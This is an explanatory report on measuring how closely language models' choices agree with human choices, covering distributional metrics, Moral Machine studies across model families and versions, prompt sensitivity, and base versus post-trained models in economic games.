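# How Consistently Language Models Agree with Human Choices Across Model Families, Sizes and Prompts

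## How agreement with human choices is measured

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science compare how language models and people answer the same questions, which come from laboratory experiments, economic games, moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and it can answer "A" or "B" much as a participant would. Its agreement with human choices is how closely its choices, or its predictions of people's choices, match the ones people made on the same questions. High agreement does not mean that a model chooses well, because people sometimes choose badly.

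Models that seem almost the same can differ greatly in how closely they agree with human choices. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave such dilemmas to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8 from human preferences, where zero would be a perfect match. Its successor, Llama 3.1, had a distance of 1.6 at the same size. How much such a difference means depends on what the researchers recorded from people, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure they used to compare the two.

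### Human choices and the models compared with them

The basic measure of human choices is the choice share, the fraction of people who picked a given option on an item. If 60 of 100 people would divert the runaway trolley, the share for diverting it is 0.60. The shares of all the options on an item add up to one and form a distribution. Moral dilemmas and opinion questions have no answer key, so the target is the distribution itself. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) makes this point against ordinary benchmark testing. Shares also depend on the population. The share for the same option might be 0.60 among American crowd workers and 0.45 in a national sample of another country, so a model that closely matches one group would not closely match the other.

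Entropy measures how much people disagree on each item. When shares p and 1 − p of people choose each of two options, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when people split evenly and 0 when everyone picks the same option. A 55–45 split has an entropy of 0.99, and an 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.72.

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT. A family usually includes several sizes, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and successive versions. Models also differ by training stage. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A post-trained model, the kind most people use, is a base model that the developer has trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Some post-trained models have also learned to work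 through a problem at length before answering. This report calls these reasoning models and the other post-trained models conversational models. Some developers publish the intermediate stages, so researchers can follow one model through its training.

The prompt formulation is the way an item is presented to the model: the wording, option order, answer format, language, and any role the model is told to play. A configuration is the combination of the prompt formulation, the model, its settings, and the method of extracting an answer. Every published figure for "a model" is measured on a particular configuration.

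### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

A single answer from a model is one letter, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each option. Researchers use one of three elicitation methods to make the two comparable.

In repeated sampling, researchers ask a model for the same choice many times and count its answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) does this for a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles, drawing many answers from each model under the same twelve promotional conditions the shoppers had faced. More draws give a finer estimate of how often a model picks each option. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes five answers per question, so an estimated share can only move in steps of 0.2. It also tests a variant that asks five paraphrases of the question once each, so differences in wording also affect the result.

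Researchers can use token probabilities to measure how likely a model is to choose each option without asking the same question repeatedly. Before a model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could emit, so if the options are labeled A and B, the researcher reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B". This works only if the developer exposes those probabilities and the options have short labels.

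The third method is to ask the model to state a distribution as percentages, such as "A: 30%, B: 70%". This may be the only practical method when the list of options is long. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to spread probability over 300 American airports and judged the other two methods infeasible at that scale.

For a one-letter answer at the standard randomness setting, repeated sampling and token probabilities both estimate how likely the model is to pick each option when it has to choose. A stated distribution instead measures how the model describes a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed the difference with a simulated coin flip. The prompt gave the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but the token probabilities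 for "H" and "T" were far from the given values. The model came much closer when it wrote out the percentages or a string of thirty flips in one go.

The same thing happens with real opinions. Meister and her co-authors had models simulate demographic groups' answers to three sets of questions, about American opinion, international opinion and interest in books. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers (defined below; lower is better) was 0.229 with stated distributions and 0.550 with token probabilities. Giving every option equal weight would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did clearly better than that baseline with stated distributions and clearly worse with token probabilities.

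Post-training is a large part of the reason, because it tends to concentrate probability on one answer. If people split 60–40 in favor of option A and a model gives A a probability of 0.98, the model matches the majority choice but gets the split badly wrong. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, helps less than one might expect. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 1.0, a model still returned identical ratings on every run in some conditions. Temperature adds little variation when the model gives the other answers almost no probability. When one model's answers do vary between runs, the variation is noise around a single judgment, whereas variation between people comes from real differences between them.

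The evidence favours stated distributions for forecasting what a population will answer, at least for post-trained models. But as Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, an accurate forecast for each item doesn't show how one person's answers relate across items. It also reveals little about what the model would do if a user asked it to choose, so anyone concerned about a model's own decisions should examine those directly.

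### Four items, two models, five measures

Suppose people have answered four two-option items, and the share who chose the majority option on each item is shown below. Model A always picks the majority option. Model B splits its answers more evenly between the two options.

| Item | Human share | Model A | Model B | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
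| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

*Majority match* is the fraction of items on which the model's favoured option is the one most people picked. Model A matches on all four items. Model B falls below one half on items 1 and 2, so it matches on the other two.

*Correlation* measures whether the model's shares rise and fall with the human shares from item to item. Model B's correlation is above 0.99 even though its shares are too low on every item, because correlation ignores a constant offset. Model A's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the model's shares, and Model A's share is the same on every item.

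*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared gaps between model share and human share, so large gaps count disproportionately. It is 0.123 for Model A and 0.013 for Model B.

*Total variation distance* (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two options, it equals the gap between the shares the distributions give to either option. Model A's gaps are 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which average 0.3375. Model B's are 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.115.

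A raw distance is hard to judge without knowing what a know-nothing guess would get. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that mostly scores post-trained models on their stated distributions, therefore convert it into a score:

100 × (1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0. Here the uniform guess is off by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, an average of 0.1625. Model A scores 100 × (1 − 0.3375/0.1625), or about −108. Model B scores 100 × (1 − 0.115/0.1625), or about 29.

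| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority match | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Correlation | undefined | above 0.99 |
| Mean squared error | 0.123 | 0.013 |
| Average TVD | 0.338 | 0.115 |
| Score | −108 | 29 |

Model A always picks the majority answer but scores far worse than uniform guessing, while the model that misses half the majorities scores better. Meister and her co-authors included a baseline like Model A, which puts all its weight on the answer that was in fact most popular. Its distance was 0.712, compared with 0.363 for the uniform guess, which would give it a score of about −96.

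The calculation above averages the uniform guess's misses over the whole dataset before dividing, as Hu and colleagues do. Dividing item by item would leave the score undefined wherever people split exactly evenly, since the denominator would be zero, and could produce extreme scores where they split almost evenly. On item 1, the uniform guess misses by only 0.05, so Model B's miss of 0.10 would give a score of −100 and lower its average from 29 to −5. Even with the averaging, the score depends on how evenly people split as well as on the model. A distance of 0.10 gives a score of 80 on a dataset where the uniform guess is off by 0.50, and 0 on one where it is off by 0.10.

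Hu and colleagues prefer TVD to the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence because the latter becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose. For Model A, it would be infinite on all four items.

Majority match is still a useful measure when the task is to guess what one randomly chosen person picked. On these items, Model A guesses correctly 66 percent of the time. A second randomly chosen person would match the first 57 percent of the time, and Model B, drawing its answers at its stated shares, would do so 53 percent of the time. Always naming the favourite is the best strategy for guessing individual choices, but it badly misrepresents how choices are distributed across a population.

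Some studies score forecasts against individual answers, usually with squared error, so part of the error comes from disagreement among people. Hou and Wang show that if a model gives probability vⱼ to option j and the human share is pⱼ, the expected squared loss is Σ(vⱼ − pⱼ)² + 1 − Σpⱼ². Only the first sum depends on the model. The rest is human disagreement, which adds 0.495 on item 1 and 0.32 on item 4 even for a forecast that matches the human shares exactly. Two models' losses can therefore be compared fairly on the same items, but differences in one model's loss across datasets mostly reflect how divided the people were.

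### When the measure changes the winner

In real data, too, correlation and error can lead to different conclusions about a model. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares models with people in an experiment on affordable housing, averaging answers within 27 combinations of party, housing tenure and item. Gemma 2 had the highest correlation with the human averages, 0.80, and a root mean squared error of 0.64. OLMo had a moderate average absolute error of 0.40, but its correlation with the human averages was about zero. Its answers were in roughly the right part of the scale but did not reflect which groups and items had higher human averages.

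In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. At an Indian dinner, for example, a guest could wait for the host or start while the food is hot. Two hundred people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States gave 4,098 judgments on 63 such scenarios. For each scenario, they said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. Six models got the same two questions.

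GPT-5.4-mini was the best model overall at matching the majority's choice, but other models came closer to people in how often they chose the preference over the norm. On personal choices, Llama-3.1-8B was closest, with an average error of 0.030 against GPT's 0.138 when the prompt gave the model no persona. On judgments of what is appropriate, DeepSeek-7B-Chat was closest, with an error of 0.073 against GPT's 0.152. Qwen-3-4B matched majorities well but had the largest error on these judgments, 0.215. It favored the preference in only 3.4 percent of its answers, while people did so in 19 to 41 percent, depending on their country. Much like Model A, Qwen matched most majorities by nearly always choosing the norm, which was usually the majority answer.

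Without a persona, each model gave one answer per item, so the share of its answers choosing a given option was either 0 or 1 on any item. The more popular human answer typically drew about 80 to 90 percent of people, so no model could have had an item-by-item error much below 0.1. Llama's error of 0.030 must therefore have been calculated from rates pooled over groups of items. A model can match a pooled rate and still allow the preference in the wrong scenarios.

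Franke and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with people can depend on whether its predictions are pooled. They had 302 people play a game of describing and identifying objects with single words, using 100 items that all shared one logical structure. GPT-3.5's predictions varied from item to item in ways the human answers did not. When the predictions were pooled over all the items in a condition, some methods of combining them fitted the human data well and others did not.

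*Whose Norms?* also tests whether models are less decisive where people are more divided. The researchers varied the persona in the prompt, measured how consistently each model answered each item, and correlated that with human consistency. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT. The order of the options also affected the answers. On personal choices, OLMo picked the norm 42 percent of the time when it was option A and 88 percent when it was option B. The main experiment randomised the order; a fixed order would have produced a different rate for OLMo.

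### The noise ceiling

Human shares are estimated from a sample, so even two groups drawn from the same population usually differ. Suppose 200 people answer item 2 from the example, 120 of them pick the majority option, and a researcher splits the 200 at random into two groups of 100. The majority option's share might be 0.56 in one group and 0.64 in the other, a TVD of 0.08. The typical gap between groups of this size is five or six percentage points. A model whose distance from the human sample is in that range may agree with people as closely as the data can show.

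The noise ceiling is the level of agreement between one sample of people and another. In the affordable-housing experiment, the average total variation distance (TVD) between two matched human samples was 0.098. The distance between the model Qwen's answers and people's was 0.561, which is too large for sampling noise to explain.

Noise affects some quantities more than others, even within one survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict answers to 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore residents. They registered the predictions before any of the 1,161 respondents had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order of the questions and ignores the size of the gaps between them. To estimate the highest correlation that noise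 in the responses would allow, they split the respondents into random halves a thousand times and correlated the halves.

| Quantity ranked across questions | Half against half | Model against full sample | Model against one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

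For average answers, the human ranking is almost free of noise, so the shortfall from 0.98 to 0.71 is the model's error. The model's result in the conservative–liberal row is much worse, but only partly because of its own error. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these questions, which were about things like windows and local shops, that the rankings from the two halves of the human sample barely matched. A correlation of 0.35 would have been a respectable result for that row.

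"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the half-against-half figure, because a model can exceed it. In the employment row, the model's correlation with the full sample is 0.57, compared with 0.55 between halves. Each half is noisier than the full sample, and comparing two halves includes noise from both, whereas a model's prediction can be free of sampling noise. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula 2r/(1 + r), turns 0.55 between halves into about 0.71 between two samples of full size. A prediction with no noise could reach roughly the square root of that, or 0.84. These formulas are exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. GPT-4.1 therefore had plenty of room to improve, even though it predicted half the respondents about as well as the other half did.

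For individuals, the equivalent check is to ask the same person twice. Hou and Wang cite a study of 1,052 American adults by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which people gave the same answer on 79.5 percent of survey items when asked again. A model that had each person's interview and earlier survey answers got 72.8 percent right, and one that had only their demographic details got 60.4 percent. The better model was about seven points short of people's own consistency, which is a more realistic target than 100 percent.

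## Fifty-two models on Moral Machine dilemmas

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave all 52 models the same prompt, so the differences in results come from the models' families, sizes and versions. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have since replaced them, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But few other studies follow so many successive releases on one task.

The human data come from the Moral Machine website, where about 2.3 million people in 233 countries made about 40 million decisions, according to Ng and Kasneci's *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026).

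### Nine attributes and one distance

The 52-model study reused the method from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023), which gives this example. A self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car continues, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The model reads both outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and must name the better one.

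The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the groups: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or unfit, female or male. The other three describe the situation: whether the potential victims are pedestrians or passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the change in a group's probability of survival when the attribute switches from one level to the other, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose 1,000 dilemmas set a young group against an old one, and a model spares the young in 750 of them. The young survive 75 percent of the time and the old 25 percent, so the AMCE for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which is about the human value. A model that always spared the young would get 1, one that always spared the old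 would get −1, and one that ignored age would get 0. The calculation attributes the whole difference to age, which is correct only if the young and old groups are alike on average in every other respect, including which label they appear under.

Each model therefore has nine effects, m₁ to m₉, and people have nine, h₁ to h₉. The distance between them is the Euclidean one:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

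Dividing the distance by three, the square root of nine, gives the typical gap per attribute. For example, a distance of 0.9 means a typical gap of 0.3.

A model that flips a coin has effects of zero, so its distance from people is the square root of the sum of the squared human effects. The published article reports human effects of roughly 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.6 to 0.7 for larger groups, 0.5 for the young, 0.3 to 0.4 for the law-abiding, 0.3 for higher status, 0.2 for the fit, and 0.1 each for women and pedestrians. The ranges reflect inconsistencies in the article's text. With these values, the coin-flipping model's distance is 1.1 to 1.2, and any model with a larger distance agrees with people less than random choice does.

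### Larger models were usually closer

Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger models tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The three 70-billion-parameter Llama models had distances of 0.7 to 0.8. The median distance for open models with more than ten billion parameters was 0.9, the same as for proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The median for open models of all sizes was 1.2, about the same as the coin-flipper's distance.

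The trend has plenty of exceptions. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was closer to people (a distance of 1.2) than the three-billion-parameter version (1.5), though a model without any human-like preferences could also get 1.2. Google's original Gemma with two billion parameters and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 both had a distance of 1.1. The gap between the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, mentioned earlier, is another exception.

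Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 75 models and reasoning modes, most released in 2024 and 2025. They ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, though the GPT and Claude sizes were third-party estimates. The rank correlation was stronger, at −0.73, and larger models varied less around the trend. Reasoning models' choices were closer to human choices than those of other models, especially at small sizes. Takemoto found no effect of release date after controlling for size.

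The fitted curve is shallow, with distance proportional to size to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take roughly a thousandfold increase. Size accounts for about half the variation between models on the logarithmic scale Takemoto used, so models of the same size can still differ widely. For example, the distance doubled between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with no change in size.

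### Updates moved agreement in both directions

| Models, oldest version first | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B: 1, 1.1, 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |
| Llama 7–8B: 2, 3, 3.1 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Llama 70B: 3, 3.1, 3.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet: 3, 3.5, 3.5 (October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: preview, later versions | 0.9, up to 1.1 |
| GPT-4: 2023 versions, January 2024, April 2024 | 0.7–0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |

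The smallest Gemma got further from people with each release. The large Llamas and GPT-4 barely moved.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku changed in opposite directions between versions 3 and 3.5. Claude 3 Sonnet spared passengers more often than pedestrians (−0.4), the unfit more than the fit (about −0.5) and people of lower status more than those of higher status (−0.3), all contrary to the human averages. Claude 3 Haiku favored pedestrians and the law-abiding more strongly than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices resembled those of Claude 3 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's resembled those of Claude 3 Sonnet.

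A model's distance from human choices can also change little when its preferences change a lot, so a stable distance is weak evidence that its choices have stayed the same. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.7, while version 002 favoured pedestrians, with an effect of 0.7. The human value is 0.1, so the gap on this attribute only shrank from 0.8 to 0.6. In a milder case, GPT-3.5's effect for sparing the law-abiding fell from 0.7 to about zero between March 2023 and January 2024, and its effect for sparing women fell from 0.5 to 0.2, while its overall distance stayed between 0.7 and 0.9.

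### Right direction, too strong

Many of the better models shared the human direction on most attributes but went too far. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report these approximate effects for the GPT-4 family:

| Attribute | People | GPT-4 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
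| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

These six gaps alone give a distance of √0.61, or 0.78, which is about what the researchers measured for most GPT-4 versions. GPT-4's preference was opposite to people's only on fitness. On the other five rows, its preferences were the same as people's but stronger, and those gaps contribute 0.52 of the 0.61.

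People's effect of 0.6 means that they spared the humans in about 80 percent of the relevant dilemmas, and GPT-4's effect of 0.9 means that it did so in about 95 percent. The two would be identical under a majority-match score. GPT-4 resembles Model A in the earlier worked example, which got the split wrong because it always picked the popular option. Takemoto had already noticed in the original four-model study that models were more uncompromising than people.

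If exaggeration is the main problem, making a model less certain should bring it closer to people. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) tested this by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while the models answered. The models became less certain, and their Moral Machine choices moved closer to the human ones. The closer match doesn't show that the models weigh the attributes as people do, because added noise pulls any extreme effect towards zero.

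Closer agreement would not always be an improvement. People more often spared those of higher status, and a model could reduce its distance from human choices by doing the same. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto note that Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors.

### A change of labels

The 52-model study used a single prompt format, so it can't show whether its results depend on that format. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, starting with Llama 2 7B and scenarios from Takemoto's original program. They first reproduced the published results for that model almost exactly. When they then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed.

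With the new labels, the model either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)". Its choices still produced nonzero effects, because the program that generated the scenarios had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two labels. With an even distribution, a model that ignored the content would spare the young and the old equally often, and the effect would be zero. In the dilemmas about group size, the larger group was under one label 6,256 times and under the other 2,086 times. A model that always chose the more frequent label would spare the larger group 75 percent of the time, for an effect of 0.5, which is close to the human value. Always choosing the other label would give −0.5. Passengers were always under one label and pedestrians under the other, so the effect there would be 1 or −1.

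Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios by the same method, and some of their strangest results look like models habitually choosing one label. On Oh and Demberg's counts, a model that always chose the label that larger groups appeared under less often would get about −0.5 for group size, 0.5 for humans over pets and 0 for obeying the law, and its distance from people would be slightly over 2. The two smaller Gemma 2 models had effects of −0.4, 0.6 and about 0, and distances of around 2.0. Such a habit would explain those results at least as well as a moral preference for saving fewer people. Llama 3.1 8B also spared smaller groups more often (−0.3) and was roughly neutral on the law, so its doubled distance may partly reflect the same kind of habit.

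The size trend could have the same cause. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested more models, two versions of the small open model OLMo still answered "Case 2" 96 and 99 percent of the time, and most of their effects were close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B split its answers 46 to 53. If large models read the options better and small ones answer by label more often, distance will fall with size even if large models are no more human-like in how they weigh lives. Takemoto's 2026 follow-up kept the earlier prompts and procedures, so its stronger correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

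The larger models still had preferences after balancing, but on many attributes these differed substantially from the ones in the original study. Oh and Demberg then tested how stable individual answers were across sixteen formulations, which combined the two sets of labels with changes such as reversing the order of the options, adding separators or turning the instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all sixteen on only 12.61 percent of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B on 1.28 percent, and Llama 2 7B on none.

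This test is strict, because one deviating answer out of sixteen makes a dilemma inconsistent. The least stable formulation printed "(B)" before "(A)", an odd layout that alone changed 52 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. A separate analysis of pairs that differed in only one attribute is more informative. Oh and Demberg compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to a changed prompt under each set of labels, and counted how often the three answers were not all the same.

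| Only difference between the groups | Llama 3.1 70B: three answers not all the same |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer characters | 22% |
| Higher or lower status | 45% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Fit or unfit | 59% |
| Female or male | 70% |

Three coin flips would give mixed results 75 percent of the time, so the model was hardly more consistent than chance on gender. It had a fairly stable preference on species and group size. The 70B model had no trouble with the task itself. When one option killed people and the other spared everyone, it picked the harmless option 99 percent of the time with the case labels and 94 percent with the letters.

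*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* reports that giving models a persona changed their decisions substantially, and that these shifts were larger than those among people.

### What the pooled effects leave out

The unequal numbers of scenarios are a smaller problem. Most models answered 50,000, a large group including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 answered 10,000, and OpenAI's o1 answered 5,000. About a sixth of the dilemmas address each of the six group attributes, so o1's effect for age is based on about 830 answers. The standard error of that effect is at most 0.035, far too small to explain the differences between versions. Llama 3 and 3.1 answered the same number of scenarios, so the problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

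The analysis drops refusals, so the effects measured for a model describe only the dilemmas it answered. People may have answered those dilemmas differently from the rest. In Takemoto's original study, Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to about 80 percent of the dilemmas and Llama 2 13B to almost none.

Averaging also hides differences between individual dilemmas. Suppose people spare the young 95 percent of the time in half the dilemmas and 55 percent in the other half. Their average is 75 percent and their effect is 0.5. A model that spares the young 55 percent of the time in the first half and 95 percent in the second has the same average and effect. It matches people perfectly on age, even though its total variation distance from them is 0.40 on every dilemma.

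An effect also doesn't show why a model chose as it did. Google's PaLM 2 spared the smaller group more often than the larger one, but when Takemoto asked for its reasons, it frequently answered that its choice would result in fewer deaths. It had apparently misread the options or was repeating a stock justification. Either way, the negative effect is poor evidence that it favoured saving fewer people.

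### Nineteen models in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, avoided some of these problems. They wrote 460 short dilemmas about the six group attributes, presented each pair of options in both orders, and used Google Translate to put everything into 107 languages. To reduce refusals, they ended the prompt with the opening words of an answer, which the model had to complete. For each attribute they recorded how often the model spared one side and measured the distance from the human shares, from 0 to a maximum of √6, or 2.45. (A gap of 0.1 between shares corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between AMCEs, so these distances aren't comparable with the ones above.)

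Of the 19 models, only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had an average distance below 0.6. Llama 3 8B was again closer to people than Llama 3.1 8B, this time with the order of the options balanced. This supports part of the earlier comparison but does not confirm that the distance doubles from one version to the next. Llama 3 8B was also closer to people than much larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B. GPT-4, the best family in the 52-model study, wasn't among the top three. GPT-4o Mini had the largest deviations. It gave nearly all-or-nothing answers and spared humans over animals every time.

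The language of the prompt changed the results considerably. Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The models' standard deviations across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, with Llama 3 8B at 14.9 and Llama 3.1 8B at 19.9. Most models agreed with humans no better in widely spoken languages than in others. Some of the variation could come from machine translation, although crowd workers checked its quality in 44 languages.

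Jin and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of the prompt, but only on Llama 3 8B and 70B and in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed on 75.9 percent of items, compared with 37.5 percent for coin flips. Pairs of paraphrases gave the same answer 81 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.56. The answers were moderately stable under rewording, more so than Oh and Demberg's results might suggest. However, paraphrasing was a milder test than changing the labels and layout. Since the other 17 models weren't tested with the paraphrases, the results don't show whether the differences between families would hold under rewording.

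The comparison also depends on whose choices the models are measured against. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto used worldwide averages, but the strength of human preferences varies by country. Ng and Kasneci use a scale on which the country with the weakest preference for sparing larger groups scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. The United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0, although people in both countries usually spare the larger group. In Ng and Kasneci's 2026 audit, four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, decided in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese which person or group a robot should help first. Often, a model chose the larger group nearly every time, which erased the differences between countries.

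## Base and post-trained versions of the same models in games and lotteries

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have different base models and went through different post-training, so either could explain the gap between them on the Moral Machine. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version removes the difference in base models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs of open models from 23 families, ranging from about 0.1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The base model usually did better at predicting 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The post-trained model usually predicted people's choices better in one-shot games and lotteries, where the prompt contained no earlier moves.

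Most pairs are one model before and after post-training, but a few differ in more than post-training. For example, SeaLLM version 2 is used as the base for version 2.5, and Code Llama's Python models are paired with the same post-trained models as its general base models.

### Four games with a history

Three of the games come from *GLEE*, an earlier project in which Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) built a website where people played economic games against language models, often exchanging written messages.

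In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and the other player accepts or rejects each proposal. Delay is usually costly because the money loses value each round. If it keeps 90 percent of its value per round, half of $100 is worth $50 in the first round and $40.50 in the third.

The persuasion game lasts 20 rounds. In each, a seller sends a message about a product and a human buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price for it. The seller profits from every sale, even of a bad product, so if there were only one round, the buyer would have little reason to believe the message. Over 20 rounds, the seller can earn or lose the buyer's trust.

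In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item. The human can accept a proposal, reject it, or leave and trade with an outsider called John, which always results in no gain or loss.

The fourth dataset comes from an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which 195 people played ten rounds each of two matrix games, where a small table lists the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

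In all four games, people's opponents were language models or strategies derived from GPT-4. The GLEE website gave the opponent a human name and did not mention it was a model. Akata's participants knew they might face a person or a machine. People therefore had little reason to treat their opponents as machines, but they were responding to a model's behaviour. Two people who bluff and retaliate against each other could produce histories unlike any in these data, and the study can't show which models would predict those better.

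### From the next token to a prediction

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the human player's role and everything that had happened so far. The prompt ended partway through a line of structured data, just before the decision, and the researchers read the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens.

Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over unrelated tokens. Dividing 0.54 by the two answers' total of 0.90 gives a predicted chance of acceptance of 0.60. In negotiation, the total covers three answers, and both rejecting and leaving count as not accepting.

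This division can hide a model's failure to answer. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002 also give 0.60, even though 99.5 percent of the model's probability is on something other than an answer. The study therefore drops a pair from a game if either version puts less than 80 percent of its probability, on average, on the answer tokens. This rule removes all eleven Gemma pairs from the persuasion game, because their post-trained versions put between 0 and 25 percent on those tokens.

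The researchers then correlated the predictions with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0. A second filter dropped any pair in which both versions had correlations below 0.3.

Even an ideal forecast would have a correlation far below 1 with individual decisions, because single decisions are noisy. Suppose people accept 70 percent of the time in half the situations and 30 percent of the time in the other half. A model that predicted these exact rates would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the individual decisions. The best base models reached 0.45 in bargaining, which may be closer to the highest achievable correlation than it seems. A model can have a high correlation and still get the overall acceptance rate wrong.

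### 213 wins to 22

| Game | Human decisions | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

With 120 pairs and four games, there were 480 possible comparisons, and the filters removed just over half of them.

| Filters applied | Base wins | Post-trained wins | Base share |
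|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 79% |
| Answer tokens only | 284 | 50 | 85% |
| Correlation only | 241 | 27 | 90% |
| Both | 213 | 22 | 91% |

The correlation filter is reasonable, since a correlation of 0.05 is not meaningfully better than one of 0.02. But it also removes most of the cases in which the post-trained version won. Without any filters, base models still win by nearly four to one. The headline ratio of almost ten to one applies only to pairs in which at least one version predicted people reasonably well.

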